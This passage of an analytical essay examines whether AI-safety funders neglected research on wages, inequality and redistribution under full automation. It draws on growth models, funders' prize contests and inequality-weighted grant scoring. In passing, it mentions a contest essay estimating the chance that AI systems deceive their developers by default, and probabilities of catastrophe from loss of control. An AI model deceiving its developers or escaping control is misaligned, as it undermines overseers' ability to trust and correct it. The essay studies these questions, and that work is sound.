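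*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (September 2026) compares redistributive policies in one model with unequal ownership. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka find that after full automation, chips and robots become the scarce input and their share of income approaches 100%. The share going to AI software approaches zero, since anyone with spare chips can run another copy, so a tax on tokens would have little long-run effect on inequality. They favor a capital tax that pays for a basic income, or "universal basic capital", in which everyone holds an equal, unsellable stake in the machines. A consumption tax would also reduce inequality, but by less.

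Their conclusion about tokens depends on software being easy to copy. A company that kept the best AI to itself could charge far more than the cost of running it, and the authors deliberately leave monopoly power unspecified. They also assume that inequality within each category of income (wages, capital and AI income) stays at its present level, so the fortunes of the two families could not diverge in their model.

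They also point out that inequality among a country's citizens can fall simply because foreigners own its machines and the profits go abroad. A ministry that looked only at the Gini coefficient might mistake this for progress.

### Whether people will still pay for people

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, argues in *AI and the Human Condition* (January 2026) that it might not matter who owned robots able to do every job, because they could also satisfy every material desire. He finds it odd to assume that such powerful AI would still obey its owners and today's property law. He also expects new kinds of work to appear, as they did when the share of Americans employed in farming fell from 81% in 1810 to about 1% two centuries later.

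Abundance doesn't guarantee that everyone can afford what they need. Everyone could if wages rose 4.6-fold, but not necessarily if wages fell by a third while landowners grew 34 times richer. Former farmworkers found jobs in factories and offices because machines could not yet do that work. Thompson's doubts about property law are harder to dismiss, though changing the law could as easily leave people with less as with more.

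His better argument is that people will always want some things from other people. Imas has been studying this demand, and described to Patel an experiment in which buyers offered real money for an art print. They valued a unique print much more when a person had made it than when AI had. When the print was one of 500, the human-made version lost much of its value, while the price of the AI version didn't change. Imas thinks buyers wanted a connection with the artist, and that patients may pay more for a doctor who delivers the diagnosis in person, even if AI does everything else.

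Trammell expects people to spend most of their money on new things that machines make. He imagines a Mongolian long ago trying to predict the effects of automation, who might have expected people to get all the yogurt and transport they could use and spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people invented many other things to buy, and singers still receive a tiny share of spending.

The disagreement affects σ, because how well machines replace workers across an economy depends partly on what customers will accept. Suppose people spend 40% of their consumption on human services, and machines make everything else. If people consume half of output and invest the rest, the labor share is 20%. If rich owners reinvest so much that consumption falls to a tenth of output, the labor share is 4%. The labor share therefore depends on how much the rich save as well as on everyone else's tastes.

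An art print sold in an experiment is weak evidence of how people would spend in an economy many times richer, and Imas would probably agree. He told Patel that economists lack data on how demand responds to prices and on which jobs are appearing and disappearing. He wants a "Manhattan Project for data" to collect it.

### Where the growth models stop

Economists can use a growth model to calculate the average wage and the labor share. This requires assumptions about how easily machines replace workers, how quickly automation advances compared with investment, and whether anything else is scarce. Forecasters already have to make most of these assumptions to predict growth, so a growth report that leaves out wages could usually have included them with little extra work. These estimates will be uncertain for the same reasons that growth forecasts are.

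Other distributional questions need evidence that nobody can get from a growth model.

| Question | What a growth model can supply | What else researchers need |
|---|---|---|
| Will average wages rise or fall? | The answer, given assumptions about technology and investment | Data on demand for human work |
| Which workers will lose? | Average pay for each type of worker in the model | Data on tasks, job changes and local labor markets |
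| Who will receive the income from capital? | The size of that income | Surveys of who owns shares, private companies, land and housing |
| Will fortunes keep diverging? | The average return on capital | Saving rates and returns at different levels of wealth |
| Which taxes would help? | The effect on output and wages, given how savers respond | Evidence on how the rich respond, and on tax havens |
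| Would a government adopt them? | Almost nothing | Research on voters, lobbying and institutions |

The largest gap in these models is politics. Imas told Patel that neither he nor Trammell includes political economy in their models, though a two-point rise in unemployment can transform a country's politics. He worries that people who lose their jobs slowly might get less help than they would in a sudden crisis. Between 1920 and 1940, automation gradually replaced American telephone operators, and many of them moved to worse-paid jobs. Such a slow transition looks better than a sudden one in a growth model because the economy has time to adjust, but it could be worse for the operators if no single year was bad enough for Congress to act.

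## Can worldview and decision-relevance be told apart?

What counts as decision-relevant depends on what the decision-maker values and believes, so the critics and the defenders could both be right. A foundation devoted to workers and one devoted to preventing extinction might both pay for research only when the answer could change a grant, yet never fund the same study, because the first has no use for a forecast of takeoff speed and the second has no use for a forecast of bookkeepers' pay.

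A donor's prior beliefs matter more when it is hard to tell whether grants worked. An environmental funder can measure water quality, but Campos and Schiff point out that a donor trying to prevent extinction gets almost no feedback. They give the example of Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI. Some people in the field think the grant sped up dangerous technology, while others think OpenAI would have raised the money elsewhere. With so little feedback, a donor has to rely on prior beliefs to decide which grants look promising, and therefore which research looks useful.

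### What "worldview investigations" were for

Open Philanthropy called its research on AI timelines "worldview investigations". According to Karnofsky's *Our Progress in 2019 and Plans for 2020*, the purpose was to identify debatable views that strongly affected how the organization divided its money among causes, examine the arguments for and against them, and help outsiders criticize them. One such view was that transformative AI had a nontrivial chance of arriving by 2036. Karnofsky wrote that he would consider it a major benefit if the investigations changed either his organization's mind or its critics' minds. Debatable views could also concern values. Karnofsky's *Worldview Diversification* (2016) gives the example of chickens, which some people think matter hardly at all compared with humans and others think matter a great deal.

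The name doesn't settle the dispute because Karnofsky used "worldview" for claims that his staff should test, while critics use it for the commitments that determine which claims the staff think to test.

The team started with several questions about AI risk. Each investigation drew on many fields and took longer than expected, so the team narrowed its work to whether there was a strong case that transformative AI was reasonably likely within a couple of decades. Lack of time explains why the team dropped the other questions, but not why it kept this one. Karnofsky reported in *Our Progress in 2020 and Plans for 2021* that by the following year the team had published several reports on the question, including Joseph Carlsmith's estimate of how much computing power would match a human brain. The team then turned to the risks of transformative AI and to some values used in health grantmaking,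 such as the worth of an extra year of healthy life.

The two explanations make different predictions about a funder's behavior, at least in their strong forms.

| Test | If the donors' worldview determined the questions | If the funder's decisions determined the questions |
|---|---|---|
| Outside criticism | The funder avoids or buries it | The funder pays for it when a large budget depends on the belief |
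| Wages and poverty outside AI | The funder shows little interest | The funder supports work that promises enough good per dollar |
| New evidence | The agenda stays the same | The agenda changes |
| Other funders | Those with other values study other subjects | Those with other decisions to make study other subjects |

### Paying for criticism

Open Philanthropy asked outsiders to review drafts of Davidson's 2021 report and published their reviews. Davidson later told a critic that two reviewers had thought explosive growth much less likely than he did, and that he had published replies explaining why he still disagreed. His estimate of the probability of human-level AI by 2100 was a quarter of Cotra's, which was also awkward for Open Philanthropy, his employer.

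Benjamin Jones raised distribution in one of the published reviews. Davidson had suggested that output could grow a hundredfold if AI gave everyone the consumption of today's rich. Jones replied that this would require explaining why incomes are so unequal, both between and within countries, and that the theories in the report were about average income. Davidson answered that AI could make up for a lack of skilled workers in poor countries, but he did not address inequality within rich ones. Davidson's next big report on AI was about takeoff speed.

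The prize contests went further by inviting attacks on the beliefs behind the AI budget. When Nick Beckstead announced the FTX Future Fund's contest in September 2022, he wrote that it was really possible that "all of this AI stuff is a misguided sideshow". He said better answers would change how the fund allocated hundreds of millions of dollars. He listed three probabilities and how far an argument would have to move each one to win $500,000.

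| Claim | Beckstead's estimate | Prize for lowering it to | Prize for raising it to |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives by 2043 | 20% | 10% | 45% |
| AGI arrives by 2100 | 60% | 30% | none |
| Loss of control leads to existential catastrophe, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 15% | 7% | 35% |

The top prize of $1.5 million would go to an entry that moved the 2043 estimate or the catastrophe estimate below 3% or above 75%. In case the fund's staff couldn't judge their critics fairly, a panel of superforecasters could recommend additional winners. One entry listed on LessWrong's *Future Fund Worldview Prize* page argued that transformative AGI by 2043 was less than 1% likely. But FTX filed for bankruptcy before the deadline, and Beckstead, who had resigned with the rest of the team, wrote that the prizes would very probably never be paid.

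Open Philanthropy ran a smaller version in 2023, with $225,000 for six essays. It asked for the probability of AGI by 2043 and the probability of an existential catastrophe from loss of control if AGI arrived by 2070. Before the judges read any essays, their answers ranged from about 10% to 45% on AGI and from about 5% to 50% on catastrophe. Two-thirds of an essay's score depended on whether it changed a judge's beliefs.

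The essay titles listed in Schukraft's *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* suggest that most of the winners were more skeptical than the funder. Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow shared a first prize for arguing that financial markets did not expect AGI, safe or unsafe, within 30 years. Halperin later worked with Davidson on models of explosive growth. David Wheaton won a second prize for an essay that estimated a less than 1% chance that AI systems would deceive their developers by default. The Forecasting Research Institute won a separate award for a tournament whose results Schukraft called "the best recent challenge to our AI worldview". Open Philanthropy had already recommended $6.3 million over three years for the institute's future research.

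A funder protecting its beliefs would be unlikely to spend money this way. It is less clear whether the criticism changed anything. Schukraft wrote that the winning essays had not, as a group, changed the judges' views very much, and he mentioned no argument in his announcement that had changed a judge's mind.

The contests also invited disagreement only on questions the donors had chosen. The Future Fund named concentration of power as one of two formidable problems that advanced AI might bring, but none of Beckstead's three probabilities concerned it. If an economist had proved that AI would arrive on the fund's schedule, remain under perfect human control and leave most people destitute, all three probabilities would have stayed the same. The economist could have competed for a $50,000 prize for work that informed the fund's overall perspective, but not for the $500,000 prizes. The contests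 therefore support the defenders' claim that safety donors would listen to criticism, but also the critics' claim that the donors decided what the criticism should be about.

### Wages and poverty outside AI

Open Philanthropy's grants on macroeconomic policy are evidence that safety donors were not indifferent to workers. From 2014 to 2021, according to its *Macroeconomic Stabilization Policy*, the organization funded research and advocacy urging American policymakers to give more weight to employment. It thought political pressure had led them to worry too much about inflation and too little about the suffering that unemployment causes. Including later work in Europe, the program made 39 grants worth more than $26 million.

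Some of this money went directly to research on pay. Open Philanthropy's *Economic Policy Institute — Macroeconomic Policy Research (2018)* records $700,000 for work on how macroeconomic policy could raise living standards for working Americans, including research on the relationship between unemployment and wage growth. The institute also received $500,000 in 2016 and $550,000 in 2020. Employ America, which argues for full employment, received $1 million in 2020.

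The program also had critics inside effective altruism. *Critique of OpenPhil's macroeconomic policy advocacy*, written before the 2022 midterm elections, argues that the 2021 grants contributed to an overly generous stimulus, which made prices rise faster than pay and left 150 million Americans poorer in real terms. A few think tanks probably had little influence on a $2 trillion stimulus, and Open Philanthropy's chief executive claimed only that they might have played a small role. Yet the critic and the funder both judged the grants by what happened to workers. One commenter quotes a rationale for the program that appeals to valuing all people equally and caring about the bargaining power of the working class.

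Spending on global poverty was much larger. Karnofsky and Berger's *Our Progress in 2021 and Plans for 2022* reports that Open Philanthropy announced $300 million in 2021 for projects recommended by the charity evaluator GiveWell, three times as much as the year before. The grants included $27 million for insecticide-treated bed nets in two Nigerian states.

These grants rule out the strong version of the critics' explanation, that donors had no interest in wages or poverty. They are consistent with a funder that compared causes by how much good it expected to do. But they also make the gap in the AI research harder to excuse, because Open Philanthropy already knew economists who studied wages and could have asked them what would happen if machines did most of the work. It stopped funding American macroeconomic policy in 2021, the year it published Davidson's report on explosive growth.

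Part of the explanation may be organizational. In 2021 Open Philanthropy split its giving into two portfolios, with Berger leading global health and wellbeing and Karnofsky leading work on the long-term future. Wages fell under Berger's portfolio and AI under Karnofsky's, so a study of wages under full automation did not clearly belong to either. Such a study could go unfunded without anyone deciding it was unimportant. A critic can fairly reply that treating AI as a subject for longtermists was itself a product of the donors' worldview.

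### How much inequality lowers the value of growth

On the health side, Open Philanthropy's method for comparing grants already accounted for who gained. Davidson (2022) explains in *Social Returns to Productivity Growth* that the method's unit, 1X, is the benefit of giving a dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year. If well-being rises with the logarithm of income, a dollar does 100 times as much good for someone on $500 a year, so cash for the very poor scores 100X. Davidson estimated that spending on research and development scored 45X, below the 1,000X bar for a grant.

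Later in 2022, Karthik Tadepalli used this framework in a post on the effective altruism movement's main forum to ask how much inequality should lower the value of economic growth. He thought the movement had neglected inequality so badly that he had to create the forum's tag for it. He started with Davidson's model and removed the adjustments that applied only to research spending. This gave a score of 169X for raising productivity growth worldwide.

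Tadepalli then made two separate adjustments. The first replaced the logarithm with a formula in which an extra dollar is worth

c^(−η)

to a person with income c. The number η determines how quickly money loses value as people get richer. Setting it to 1 gives the logarithm, but studies of how people behave suggest that about 1.5 is more realistic. With the logarithm, a 10% raise is worth the same to everyone. When η is 1.5, a 10% raise for someone on $50,000 is worth only

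(50,000 / 500)^(1 − 1.5) = 0.1

times as much as a 10% raise for someone on $500. Growth looks less valuable because much of the gain goes to people who are already well off or will be by the time they receive it. Tadepalli calculated that the score fell from 169X to 16X, a reduction of about 90%.

Berger, by then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, found a mistake in the spreadsheet. Scores in this framework compare the benefit of growth with that of handing out cash. Tadepalli had used the new formula for growth but still used logarithms for cash, so the comparison mixed two measures of well-being. When Berger used the new formula for both, the score was 130X, a reduction of 23%, which he rounded to 25%. Tadepalli agreed and changed the post's title and conclusion.

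The second adjustment kept the logarithm but dropped the assumption that everyone's income grows at the same rate. Suppose one person earns $20,000 and another earns $80,000, and their combined income grows by 10%. If each gets a 10% raise, total well-being rises by 2 × ln(1.10), or 0.191. If the poorer person gets 4% and the richer person gets the rest, which is 11.5%, it rises by

ln(1.04) + ln(1.115) = 0.148,

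or 22% less. Using data on American incomes since 1976, Tadepalli found that unequal growth reduced the score from 169X to 108X, or by 36%. The spreadsheet error did not affect this figure, though it describes only one country, in a period when inequality rose unusually fast.

The exchange reflects well on both men. Tadepalli could test the framework because Open Philanthropy had published it, and one of the organization's leaders checked an outsider's arithmetic. But the correction made the criticism much weaker, so it is weak evidence of how the funder would have treated an error whose correction made the criticism stronger. Berger also noted that the answer depends on whose dollars are used for comparison. When η is 1.5, a dollar is worth 1,000 times as much to someone on $500 as to someone on $50,000, instead of 100 times. Growth would lose far more than a quarter of its value when measured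 against cash for the very poor.

None of these figures could have changed a decision about direct spending on research, because its score of 45X was already far below the bar of 1,000X before any reduction. Inequality could have mattered for something like lobbying for skilled immigration, which Davidson thought might exceed the bar. A cause that scored 1,300X would drop to 832X after a 36% reduction and lose its funding. Tadepalli's revised view was that inequality could matter in close comparisons but would not change the value of growth by an order of magnitude.

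It would be a mistake to apply his percentages to full automation, because they come from a period when growth raised most people's incomes, if unequally. Full automation could lower most people's incomes even as output rose sharply. In the earlier example of a hundred people, growth lowered total well-being by 3.7 when ten people owned all the machines and raised it by 26 when everyone owned equal shares, so concentrated ownership removed about 114% of the value of growth. Full automation might instead raise wages several-fold, in which case the reduction could be modest, and past American incomes can't show which will happen.

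Davidson set this possibility aside in his report. He wrote that if research today brought forward a technology like advanced AI, Open Philanthropy saw a stronger case for reducing the long-term risks than for speeding up its development. So the part of the organization that gave a hundredfold weight to a poor person's dollar left AI to colleagues, who seldom asked who would receive the gains. This fits both explanations, because the answer was of no immediate use to a funder focused on catastrophe but might have been useful to one with different beliefs.

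### Whether the agenda changed with the evidence

Open Philanthropy did change course in other fields when circumstances changed, as a funder would if it cared more about results than about a fixed list of subjects. Karnofsky and Berger said the American macroeconomic grants were ending because the economy had recovered rapidly from the pandemic recession. They also planned little further work on American immigration policy, partly because reform had become less likely.

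The AI agenda was slower to include distribution. The organization spent hundreds of millions of dollars a year trying to help poor people, and Davidson's estimate of at least a 10% chance of explosive growth gave it a reason as early as 2021 to ask how such growth would affect them. It did not issue a call for that work until June 2026.

Defenders can argue that the delay carried little risk on Davidson's figures. If a 10% chance were spread evenly over the rest of the century, only about 0.6 percentage points would fall in the first five years. A study of taxes in an automated economy might well have gone out of date before any government needed it. By 2026 AI could do much more, the work was more urgent, and there were more useful projects. But colleagues working on catastrophic risk started before AI became dangerous because they thought preparation would take years, and building a tax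 system also takes years.

The 2026 call supports the defenders, since a funder with a fixed worldview would not have issued it at all. But the delay somewhat favors the critics, because a funder that applied the same foresight to poverty as to catastrophe would probably have issued the call sooner.

### Funders with other values

Researchers and donors outside AI safety have long asked different questions about AI than those within it. Campos and Schiff contrast donors who focus on extreme risks with the field of AI ethics, which grew out of concerns about autonomous weapons, lost jobs and biased algorithms, and pays particular attention to power and inequality. They caution that the two groups overlap and that people in both may worry about job losses. The foundations and AI companies that now fund labor research fit the same pattern.

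Critics and defenders both expect this pattern, critics because funders have different values and defenders because funders have different decisions to make. Funders tend to differ in both, so the pattern can't show which explanation is right. A better test would compare cases where the decisions differ but the values are the same, or the reverse.

Coefficient Giving's June 2026 call comes close to the first kind of comparison. The call and the organization's AI program had the same main donor and chief executive, but the staff who wrote the call were choosing grants on health and poverty instead of catastrophe. They asked about jobs, taxes and cash transfers. This favors the defenders, since the questions changed with the decision while the donor stayed the same. It isn't a clean test, because the health staff may care more about present-day poverty than their colleagues do, and AI had advanced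 a great deal by the time they wrote.

The reverse comparison needs a funder with different values that also had to decide, as Open Philanthropy did in 2020, how to divide a fortune between AI and causes like malaria. Such a funder would be hard to find, because even weighing those two causes against each other takes an unusual set of beliefs. Open Philanthropy's internal records would be more useful. If staff considered studying wages under full automation and rejected the idea because no grant depended on the result, the defenders are right about why the study was missing. If nobody proposed such a study, the critics have the better explanation.
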